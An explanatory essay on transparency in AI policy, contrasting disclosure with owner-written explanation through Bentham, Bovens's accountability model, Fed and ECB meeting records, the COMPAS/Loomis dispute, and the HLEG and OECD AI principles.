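# Transparency of AI Systems: Disclosure, Explanation and Who Decides What Is Shown

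## Transparency as seeing for oneself, and its place in accountability

In politics and law, transparency means that outsiders can see what an institution does and how it works. The word comes from optics, where a transparent material is one that people can see through. Citizens want transparency from governments, and shareholders want it from companies. More recently, people have also wanted it from artificial intelligence systems, such as those that score loan applicants, select tax returns for inspection, rank posts on social networks or answer questions in a chat window.

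The word "transparency" covers two different practices, disclosure and mediated explanation. A restaurant whose guests worry about hygiene could put its kitchen behind a glass wall and let anyone walk in and look around. This is disclosure, in which the owner releases the thing itself and outsiders examine it. For a ministry, the thing itself is mostly documents and data; for an AI system, it also includes software. The restaurant could instead keep the kitchen closed and print a card describing how its cooks work. This is mediated explanation, which gives outsiders an account written by someone else, usually the owner, while the thing itself may stay hidden. The card may be honest, and it may even be more useful than the view, since watching the kitchen doesn't show guests where the fish came from. But the restaurant chose what the card says, and the restaurant is the party the guests wanted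 to check, which scholars call the target of transparency.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that AI policy has slid from the first practice to the second, so that the target now decides what outsiders see. How much this matters depends on what seeing for oneself was meant to achieve.

### The window

The appeal of transparency owes much to the image of a window. In *The Digital Rear Window*, the Finnish legal scholar Ida Koivisto distinguishes the word's literal meaning, in which someone looks through a pane at a scene, from its metaphorical meaning, in which a citizen gets reliable information about how others use power. The metaphor gets its credibility from the literal case, where "we need no explanations when we can witness reality with our own eyes." Koivisto's earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box* (2020), called this the "promise of unmediated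 visibility", where "unmediated" means that nobody stands between the viewer and the thing viewed.

People have reason to trust what they see for themselves over an account they are given. Whoever gives an account chooses what to mention and may have reasons to flatter. A person who looks for herself can choose where to look, and may notice something that nobody thought to mention or that somebody hoped to leave out. Other people can look at the same thing and tell her if she has misread it. Eyewitnesses can still be wrong, but their errors are their own and do not all favor the system's owner.

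The historian Daniel Jütte (2023) takes the metaphor of transparency literally and tells its history as a history of the glass window. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, glass dates back to Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, and its use in windows began with the Romans. The political idea of transparency is much more recent.

### Publicity, and the right to documents

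The English jurist and philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) called transparency "publicity". In his essay "On Publicity", he wrote that "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy" (quoted in the collection WIST) and concluded that no regular government should make a system of it. He wanted legislative assemblies, the subject of the essay, to publish their proceedings, employ shorthand writers to record speeches and admit the public to their sittings. He also wanted them to tolerate unofficial reports, because an official reporter with a monopoly could grow careless or dishonest. He allowed exceptions, for instance where publicity would help an enemy or hurt the innocent.

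Bentham's more famous scheme, the Panopticon, applied the same device to prisoners. It was a building where an inspector could watch every inmate while staying out of sight, "a new mode of obtaining power of mind over mind". A modern editor of Bentham's letters on the prison closely links the sixth letter to his work on publicity. In that letter, Bentham wants the prison doors open to the curious public, so that the inspector is watched too. According to *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), trust and distrust go together for Bentham. Koivisto, like the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, instead treats transparency as the opposite of trust, because someone who can see what is happening does not need to take anyone's word for it.

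Sweden had already made publicity a legal requirement when Bentham wrote, through its Freedom of the Press Act of 1766, which let people obtain and print official documents. The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act in 1966. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who is refused can sue. The European Union's equivalent, Regulation 1049/2001, covers documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and applicants need not give a reason. In *Turco v Council* (2008), which Busuioc and colleagues cite, the EU's Court of Justice repeated the rationale that openness lets citizens take a closer part in decisions and makes the administration more legitimate and more accountable to them.

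Under all of these laws, the applicant asks for a document that already exists. Officials can refuse to release it or black out parts of it, but they may not write a new one to answer the request. Institutions can also publish documents without waiting for a request, through public registers and databases.

How well this works depends heavily on the officials. Leiden University's *How accessible is information from Dutch public authorities to journalists?* (2023) reports on a survey of 256 journalists, who complained that requests take too long and yield too little. In Australia, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), described a government that had won office partly on a promise of openness and then handled information requests worse than its predecessor. The article blamed the attitude that information is a privilege for government to grant more than it blamed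 a shortage of staff. According to the press-freedom organisation ECPMF, the European Commission held that it does not normally have to register text messages as documents. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU bodies, disagreed. In such disputes, the body under scrutiny makes the first decision about whether there will be anything to disclose at all.

### Was there an original meaning?

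Busuioc and colleagues' description of disclosure as the original core meaning of transparency is historically doubtful. Berger and Owetschkin (2019), in *Contested Transparencies, Social Movements and the Public Sphere*, treat transparency as a "travelling keyword" that is at once a demand, a norm, a perception and a principle. People apply it to organisations, their inner selves, relationships, and the way a country deals with a past dictatorship. The titles of the major access laws use other terms, such as freedom of the press, freedom of information and public access. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, trace transparency as a tool of governance to the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which makes the political keyword much newer than the right to documents. Busuioc and colleagues partly concede this by also calling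 transparency a "floating signifier", a term that people can give different meanings.

So the etymology cannot settle much. If disclosure deserves priority, that has to be because of what outsiders can do with it.

Koivisto raises a harder problem, which is that outsiders may be unable to see governance directly because, unlike a kitchen, it has no visible shape. They see minutes, statistics, reports and performances, which people made deliberately and with motives. Koivisto therefore calls transparency "icono-ambivalent", meaning that it involves distrust of images but cannot do without them. People tend to forget the medium while they look. Koivisto borrows an example from the anthropologist Mattijs van de Port, who notes that we call a photograph unflattering but hardly anyone says so of a mirror, although the mirror also shows a flat image, and a reversed one. *Thinking inside the box*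 even argues that transparency is inherently performative, so it can never keep its promise. This is awkward for Busuioc and colleagues, who use that paper's phrase "promise of unmediated visibility" to describe what has gone missing.

The awkwardness is real but less damaging than it first seems, because mediation comes in degrees. A recording of a committee meeting leaves out the glances under the table. A transcript also loses the tone of voice, minutes lose most of the words, and a press release may leave out the quarrel. Somebody made each of these, but the press release is much more mediated than the recording. Raw material gives officials fewer chances to "cook" it, a term Busuioc and colleagues take from the political scientists Gregory Michener and Katherine Bersch. An institution that releases an existing file can do as little as grant access to it, whereas one that explains the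 file writes the whole explanation itself.

Two practical questions help to place a given case: whether the material existed before anyone outside asked for it, and whether the outsider can choose what to ask for next. The owner of the open kitchen decided which rooms to put behind the glass, and the ugly work may happen in the basement. A visitor can still ask to see the basement, but someone who has only read the card would first have to know that there is one.

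Raw material is harder to read, and Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure can mean giving up some simplicity. A thousand pages of minutes may leave an ordinary citizen less informed than one honest page of summary. The usual answer is that citizens do not have to read the minutes alone, but this depends on the people and bodies who do the reading.

### Accountability in three steps

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to count what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens tells this story in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* partly because the relationship has since reversed, so that authorities now answer to citizens.

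By 2007, when Bovens's article came out, "accountability" had come to mean roughly "good government", and he compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a minister or a journalist. Their exchange has three steps.

1. **Information.** The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, with data on what it did, how, and with what result. After a failure this usually includes explaining and justifying.
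2. **Questioning.** The forum can interrogate the actor, and can doubt both the information and the conduct.
3. **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face something as a result: a fine, a disciplinary measure, a call to resign, a ruined reputation.

Bovens's example of the last step is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. Publicity had meanwhile also damaged her career. Consequences can come from a body other than the forum itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste but cannot punish it, so they leave that to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister. A sanction does not have to follow in every case, but for Bovens the possibility of one distinguishes being held to account from "non-committal provision of information".

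Transparency covers only the first step of accountability, and not necessarily all of it. Bovens says it is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A ministry can put a million pages online and never have to answer questions about them. Busuioc and colleagues agree, and add that if nobody uses the information, accountability has failed, not transparency. That is fair, but by the same reasoning we cannot credit disclosure alone when things go well.

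Critics who accept this model cannot object to explanation as such, because accountability requires it. Bovens's shortest definition of accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which restates the same three steps, includes the duty to give reasons in the first. A forum that received only files would know what an official did but might never learn why, which is often what it has to judge. Critics can still object to explanation that goes to the general public, at a time the actor chooses, with no one entitled to answer back. Bovens excludes such explanation too, since neither propaganda nor an account that the actor is free to give or withhold counts as accountability. The restaurant's card becomes part of accountability once a health inspector can read it, enter the kitchen and close the restaurant.

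### Fire alarms

Forums have little time, and a parliament cannot read every file that every agency produces. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways for the United States Congress to oversee agencies. With police patrols, Congress inspects agencies itself, which takes a lot of time and effort. With fire alarms, it waits for outsiders, such as citizens and interest groups, to complain and then looks into the complaint. Relying on fire alarms can make Congress look inactive, which observers long took as a sign that it had lost control of the bureaucracy. When a legal scholar or journalist reads a tedious document, people who never open it also benefit, because the reader can alert a forum to problems.

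The arrangement has known weaknesses. Kathleen Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise alarms are, by definition, affected by the agency's decisions. Congress therefore has reason to discount what they report. Cameron and Gordon (2023), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, study voters who depend on challengers and interest groups for warnings about politicians, and find that the effect of a warning depends partly on whether anyone can verify it. The need for verification is probably accountability theory's best argument for disclosure. If an interested critic accuses an agency that has published only its own explanation, the forum has one party's word against the other's. If the underlying record is open, the forum can check both accounts against it.

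Sometimes no one is there to notice and report problems. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking local press follow the state agencies less closely. Greater transparency alone would not make up for this lack of scrutiny.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the whole sequence and how slowly it can unfold. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and Busuioc and colleagues recount that thousands of children ended up in foster care. Journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the matter for years. The data protection authority investigated, a parliamentary committee questioned those responsible in 2020, and the government resigned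 in January 2021. Parents who had tried to challenge the system on their own had made much less progress. Officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so".

### What there is to see in an AI system

A black box is a system whose inner workings outsiders cannot follow. To open one, someone would have to release at least one of three things.

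Source code is the instructions that programmers write. In an older kind of program, the code contains the rule. If a benefits office refuses everyone above a certain income, a patient reader can find the line of code that sets the limit. For systems that learn, programmers instead supply a large stock of examples, the training data, and a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, the model's weights, until the system's outputs fit those examples. A large modern model has billions of weights or more. The code of such a system shows how it learned, but often reveals almost nothing about what it learned. Training data can show that the examples were skewed. Outsiders who have the weights can run the model on cases of their own choosing, although reading the numbers one by one would tell them almost nothing.

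An AI system can therefore be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex to follow, or both. Larsson and colleagues use a finer division, made by the sociologist Jenna Burrell in 2016, with three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the mismatch between a model's mathematics and the ways humans make sense of things. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* gives much the same list. Most people cannot read code, but someone qualified can read it for them, as with a thousand pages of minutes. An owner, a court or a legislature can reverse a decision to keep a system secret.

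Complexity is a serious reason to ask for explanation, because full disclosure doesn't remove it. An engineer who has the code, the data and the weights may still be unable to say why a model turned down a particular applicant. Someone has to explain the system, and its owner often knows it best.

The owner of a system can blame complexity when the obstacle is secrecy or poor record-keeping, and outsiders without access cannot tell the difference. For the Dutch parents, secrecy or poor record-keeping was at least part of the obstacle. Officials told the parents that they could not access the inputs, but listing which facts about a family went into an assessment requires no advanced mathematics.

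## Central banks: releasing the record or explaining the decision

Central banks used complexity as a reason to explain themselves well before AI policymakers did. They set interest rates using forecasts that most citizens cannot assess. When outsiders wanted to see how the European Central Bank (ECB) reaches its decisions, the bank offered to explain them. The United States Federal Reserve, under pressure from Congress, released transcripts of its meetings. Economists have since used those transcripts to measure how people behave once they know outsiders will read what they said.

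### The ECB's definition

The ECB's Governing Council decides monetary policy for the euro area. It consists of the bank's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the national central banks. The bank's statute makes the Council's meetings confidential and lets the Council choose whether to publish the outcome. The president has given a press conference after policy meetings since the bank's early days, which the ECB describes as a first among central banks. But the bank published no written account of the Council's discussions until 2015.

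Under pressure to be more open, the ECB argued in its annual reports that releasing information was only part of transparency. The other part was "structuring that information in such a way that the public can understand it", and central banks also had to explain how they interpreted their mandates. On its website, under the heading *Transparency*, the ECB now promises "all relevant information" on its strategy, assessments, decisions and procedures. Under either definition, the ECB decides how to structure the information and what is relevant.

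Since January 2015 the European Central Bank has also published an account of each monetary policy discussion, four weeks after the meeting. Mario Draghi, then the bank's president, had set out the format in a speech in Amsterdam, *Monetary policy communication in turbulent times* (2014). The accounts would give the main arguments without names, to protect the members' independence and their collegial way of deciding. The concern about independence is serious because the bank's Governing Council sets a single interest rate for countries whose economies may need different rates. A governor who argued for the rate that suited the euro area could face trouble at home if the account named her.

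The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its policy meetings but keeps the minutes closed for thirty years, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the first account with the minutes until about 2045. When the bank announced the accounts, it also moved its policy meetings to a six-week cycle. Tom Rogers of the consultancy EY suspected that it wanted the extra time to edit the accounts heavily, Quartz reported in *Mario Draghi's idea of richer ECB communication is to hold fewer press conferences*.

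The legal scholar Deirdre Curtin, who later made the same complaint about AI policy with Busuioc and Almada, regards all this as a deliberate strategy. By explaining its decisions instead of releasing the raw record, the bank kept control of what it revealed, when, and with what slant. Curtin's article *'Accountable Independence' of the European Central Bank* (2017) adds that this control mattered more after the financial crisis, when the bank had become the most powerful supranational institution of its time and influenced the economic decisions of troubled member states. Curtin finds a clear democratic deficit.

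The ECB does answer some outside questions. Each year the European Parliament passes a resolution on the bank's annual report, and the bank publishes a reply. In 2017 the campaign group Transparency International reviewed the bank's openness. The ECB, which published the diaries of its Executive Board members, welcomed the dialogue but said that some of the group's recommendations fell outside its mandate or had no basis in the Treaty. Petit (2017), in *Balancing independence with accountability*, judges that the bank's early reliance on communication made its accountability somewhat weak, and that later practices improved it but did not guarantee that anyone could fully hold the bank to account.

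Releasing more documents might not provide that guarantee either. *Reconciling Independence and Accountability at the European Central Bank* lists the "indiscriminate increase of transparency" among remedies that are supposed to provide accountability but don't, because they focus on procedure and neglect the substance of decisions.

### The tapes in Washington

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve and normally meets eight times a year. When every seat is filled, nineteen people take part in its discussions: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. Twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time.

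Federal Reserve staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They recorded over the tapes, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. Members believed the tapes were simply erased, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, while a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to become more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, opposed releasing anything verbatim. He had warned that members would stop airing half-formed ideas if the public could soon read them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed within weeks to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Outsiders can now read what each member said, with light editing and minor redactions.

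Researchers have learned things from the transcripts that the Fed's own explanations left out. For *The FOMC* (2005), the economist Ellen Meade used them to code who disagreed with Greenspan's proposals. Disagreement ran at around 30 percent in the discussions of interest rates, compared with 7.5 percent in the official votes. A column co-written by the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko attributes such disagreements more to members' different beliefs about how monetary policy affects the economy than to disputes over data. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) uses the transcripts to measure the chair's power. It estimates that the chair's preferred change in policy passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect.

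Transcripts also let critics examine a particular failure. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* looks at how the committee came to think as it did during the financial crisis. It identifies five participants who had broadly understood the situation, which would not have been possible from a summary without names.

### Fewer dissents

The 1993 discovery gave researchers an unusually clean test. Up to October of that year, nearly all members thought they were speaking in private. From November, they knew that anyone could read their words after five years. They had not chosen this change, and it surprised most of them.

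Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish transcripts of its policy meetings to test whether publication makes people reluctant to disagree. Their theory rests on career concerns, meaning that members care what outsiders will think of their competence. A member who is unsure of her own judgement may prefer being wrong along with her colleagues to being wrong alone. Over 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, they found that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often after the decision than before it. The working paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports the effect both for interest rates and for the "bias", the committee's signal about its likely next move.

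*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives counts from Meade's data for voting members only, so its rates of disagreement are lower than Meade's. Members voiced dissent in 48 of 325 cases (15 percent) in the four years before 1993 and in 27 of 320 (8 percent) in the four years after. Formal votes against the chair fell from 35 to 13. Easier decisions probably don't explain the drop, since the committee changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

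Still, a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The economy recovered, and the Taylor rule, a new way of thinking about interest rates, appeared in 1993 and may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing members with one another. If career concerns drive the response to publication, newcomers should respond more than veterans, whose reputations already stand. Their main sample covers the nineteen members who were serving when the news broke, from 1989 to 1997. They estimated:

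yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φ(Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here y is some feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as the number of questions, and E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system. T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. The term α absorbs each member's personal habits, and δ absorbs whatever affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient φ measures how the effect of an extra year of experience changed once the transcripts were going to be public. If φ is negative, newcomers increased the behavior relative to veterans.

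For the count of numbers a member used when discussing the economy, φ was −0.21. Over a twenty-year gap in experience, that amounts to about four more numbers per meeting for the newcomer. The average before 1993 was about eight. Hansen and colleagues express this difference as a percentage change and call it the rookie effect.

They calculated it separately for the two main parts of a meeting. In the first, members reported on the state of the economy, drawing mostly on weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted.

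| Change for newcomers relative to veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no significant change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no significant change | −52% |
| Predicted chance of agreeing with the chair | not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues also ran a topic model, a program that groups words into themes by which ones tend to occur together. After 1993, newcomers' choice of topics moved away from the committee's average in the first part of the meeting. In the second part, they kept to fewer topics and sounded more like their colleagues.

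Publication seems to have had two effects on newcomers. They prepared more, which economists call the discipline effect, but they also took less part in the policy debate and conformed more. Hansen and colleagues found no such pattern when they repeated the analysis with a made-up change in October 1990. The evidence on preparation is firmer than the evidence on dissent. Hansen and colleagues predicted a member's chance of agreeing from the member's mix of topics, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the model used 70 topics instead of 40. When they applied the stricter comparison to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, newcomers dissented less, but the difference was not significant.

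To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by checking whether the topics a member raised turned up later in what other members said. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 percent, depending on how similarity is measured. They conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss. They add that this alone does not prove that monetary policy improved, since members can also take up a bad idea.

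Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, address that gap. They fitted a model of the committee to records from 1970 to 2008 and estimated how often members recommended the right policy, tighter in a boom and looser in a recession. Publication reduced dissent but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, although members did worse in booms. Unlike Hansen and colleagues, Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that extra effort matters much for people with large staffs. In their model, members who lean towards low or high rates suppress that leaning to look competent and unbiased. If that is right, losing some of the dissent did no harm. But the finding in favor of publication depends on how accurately the model infers which policy was correct at each meeting.

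### Where the argument goes instead

A transcript covers only the official meeting. Greenspan predicted that publication would lead members to settle their positions in one-on-one talks beforehand and only announce them at the meeting. Swank and colleagues built a theory around this idea and found testimony that fits it. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors met on the Monday before each FOMC meeting and had a more genuine exchange there than in the next day's prepared presentations. The regional presidents did not attend these Monday meetings.

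But Meyer arrived after the change, so he could not say from experience whether such talks had been rarer before it. The talks also cannot explain everything that Hansen and colleagues found, because the results grew stronger when the researchers left out every governor except Greenspan.

In *Is the ECB Sufficiently Accountable and Transparent?*, Bini-Smaghi and Gros also predict that publishing detailed minutes would push the ECB's real debate into informal meetings. They argue that outsiders would do better to question the bank on the substance of its policy.

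### The case for each

The ECB's best argument against publishing a full record of its meetings is that publication changes how members talk. The public may end up with a complete record of members reading out statements. In the FOMC's policy discussions, members asked on average 29 percent fewer questions after 1993 than before. The damage could well be greater at the ECB, because national governments have an interest in what each governor says.

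An explanation also arrives while it can still make a difference. Journalists can question the ECB's president on the day of the decision. The FOMC's transcripts for 2008 came out in early 2014, just after Ben Bernanke, who had chaired those meetings, left office. In Bovens's three steps, a press conference allows some questioning. A transcript released five years later gives the forum better information, but the officials it would question may have left by then. In *Transparency and banking supervision* (2015), a speech he gave as a member of the ECB's supervisory board, Angeloni also makes the familiar point that more information is not always better.

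Outsiders cannot check the ECB's explanation. The Fed's statements also sounded unanimous, and outsiders know how much disagreement there was only because they can read the transcripts. The evidence that disclosure makes members more cautious also comes from disclosed records. Nobody outside the ECB can run the same study on its Governing Council, so the claim that confidentiality keeps its debates frank rests largely on the word of participants.

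A central bank can both explain its decisions promptly and release transcripts later, as the Fed does. A Fed chair who gives a misleading account of a meeting can expect scholars to compare it with the transcript after five years, while an ECB president can expect that comparison only after thirty.

The Bank of England chose a compromise. Its rate-setters had come to spend the first day of their meetings in open debate and the second reading out prepared positions. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, after eight years, and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues favor this policy because people who have already reached a decision have little reason to conform. However, it prevents outsiders from seeing members change their minds.

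All of these drawbacks arise because people change what they say when they expect others to read it. This is a reason to be careful about releasing records of deliberation, but a much weaker reason to withhold data or a rule already in use. For example, publishing the formula a benefits office uses to select families for investigation does not change the formula, though officials may be more careful about what they write down when they discuss the next one.

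## How transparency came to mean explainability in AI policy

Early advocates of transparency about government algorithms wanted to see the rules in use. In 2008 the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that companies selling automated decision systems to public agencies should release the source code. Frank Pasquale's 2015 book *The Black Box Society* popularised the image of the black box (Larsson and Heintz, *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, 2020). A dispute then arose over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. By 2019 the leading international guidelines called mainly for explanations.

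### A secret score in court

COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending, and violent reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs a person's answers.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS charts, which put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless listed the score among the reasons for ruling out probation.

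Loomis appealed. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the program had produced it. He cited *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found that a death sentence violated due process because the judge had relied partly on a report that the defense never saw.

In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the majority rejected the comparison. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which included twelve earlier arrests, but not what the program did with those answers. On that point, the court cited Northpointe's guide for practitioners, according to which the scores rest largely on criminal history.

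The court reviewed studies of COMPAS's accuracy rather than simply trusting the company, but the studies conflicted. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the program predicted reoffending there, but the department's 2010 study found it reliable. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study. The court ruled that judges may consider the score but may not let it decide the case. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. That warning does not explain how much a judge should discount the score because of the secrecy.

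Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. At the hearing the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program works, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it without comment and then cited the company's publications. In Bovens's terms, the justices had some information but had refused to hear from the party best placed to answer questions about it. Access to the model would have helped the court, and so would more explanation.

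### What outsiders could find out about COMPAS

Two months before the ruling, the investigative newsroom ProPublica had published an analysis of scores and criminal records for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a high-risk rating that proved wrong, and white defendants were more likely to receive a low-risk rating that proved wrong. Northpointe disputed the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder, attributed ProPublica's findings to faulty statistics and concluded that ProPublica had not shown racial bias in COMPAS.

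Part of this dispute was about what fairness means. ProPublica compared how often the program flagged people in each group who did not reoffend, while Northpointe asked whether a given rating meant the same chance of reoffending in each group. A tool can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10 percent. Releasing the model would not show which measure matters more.

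The other part of the dispute was about how the program works, and releasing the model would have settled much of it. ProPublica had used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and found that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history. The regression assumed that each additional year of age has the same effect.

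Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption. Northpointe had published the form of its formula for violent reoffending, though not the weights w:

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocation and education) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

If this is right, people with no record before their current arrest should have roughly the lowest possible score for their age. Those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues found that the line was bent for both the violent and general scores. Each year of age lowered the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, about 0.032 from 33 to 50, and about 0.021 after that.

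The bend matters because Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger, and a regression that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute some of it to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race barely helped predict what remained of the score. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends only weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But this too is a conjecture, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and only the company can say whether their reconstruction is right.

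Outsiders could not agree on how many facts about a person go into the score. Rudin and colleagues wrote of 137 variables. Replying to different researchers who had used the same number, equivant stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of the 137 concern a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. Two Northpointe representatives also answered Rudin's group in print, and the group replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Readers of such an exchange can compare the two accounts but cannot check either against the program itself.

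ProPublica's work was easier to check because it had released its data. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in that data. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year follow-up data, which made reoffending look more common than it was. Correcting this did not substantially change the error rates at the center of ProPublica's story.

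The secrecy affected individuals more directly. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. The Wisconsin court had treated a defendant's chance to check the answers as a substantial safeguard. Rodríguez checked his and found the mistake, but he could not show that it had changed his score because he did not have the formula.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that when a commercial score is secret, defendants may lose due process, courts cannot easily tell whether the inputs were correct, and no independent party guarantees that the score is accurate or fair. This conclusion does not depend on whether ProPublica was right about race.

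### The vocabulary changes

While lawyers argued about secrecy, computer scientists were working on how to make complex AI systems understandable. In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a program on explainable AI (XAI). It funded methods that would let the people who work with a system, such as intelligence analysts, understand its outputs and judge when to trust them. These methods were meant for users rather than for outsiders trying to hold the system's owner to account. Larsson and Heintz describe a similar motive in the wider field, where developers hoped that explanations would persuade people to use systems they had distrusted.

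Policy writers adopted this vocabulary alongside the older one. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle. The researchers treated eight terms as one principle: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing. A company's promise to communicate clearly therefore counted the same as a campaign group's demand for source code. The figure shows wide agreement on a family of terms, but not how many of the 73 documents called for letting outsiders see anything.

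There seems to be much less agreement on the details. Jobin and colleagues found proposals to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, its possible impact, and even investments in AI. Data protection offices and nonprofit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. Private companies issued 19 of the documents, slightly more than government agencies did. Most documents presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Only a few connected it with participation and democracy, which had been the main reason for the EU's law on access to documents.

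In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines that made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group described it as "including traceability, explainability and communication". Traceability means keeping records of the data and the process behind a decision. Explainability means that people can understand the decision, with explanations adapted to whoever receives them. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. Andrada, Clowes and Smart complain in *Varieties of Transparency* that the group never defined transparency further.

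Traceability comes closest to disclosure, because it produces records that somebody could release. But the group asked for good records without giving the public a right to see them. It placed audits under a different requirement, accountability, and added that a system could be auditable without its intellectual property being open to everyone. The guidelines therefore did provide for inspecting AI systems, but no longer called this transparency.

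The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles a month later. One of them, "Transparency and explainability", asks those who develop or run AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", so that people understand AI in general, know when they are dealing with it, and can understand and challenge its results. In 2024, the OECD added sources of data to what people should be told about a result, but only "where feasible and useful". Under these principles, unlike under an access law, the organisation that runs the system decides what information is meaningful and, since 2024, whether naming the data sources is useful.

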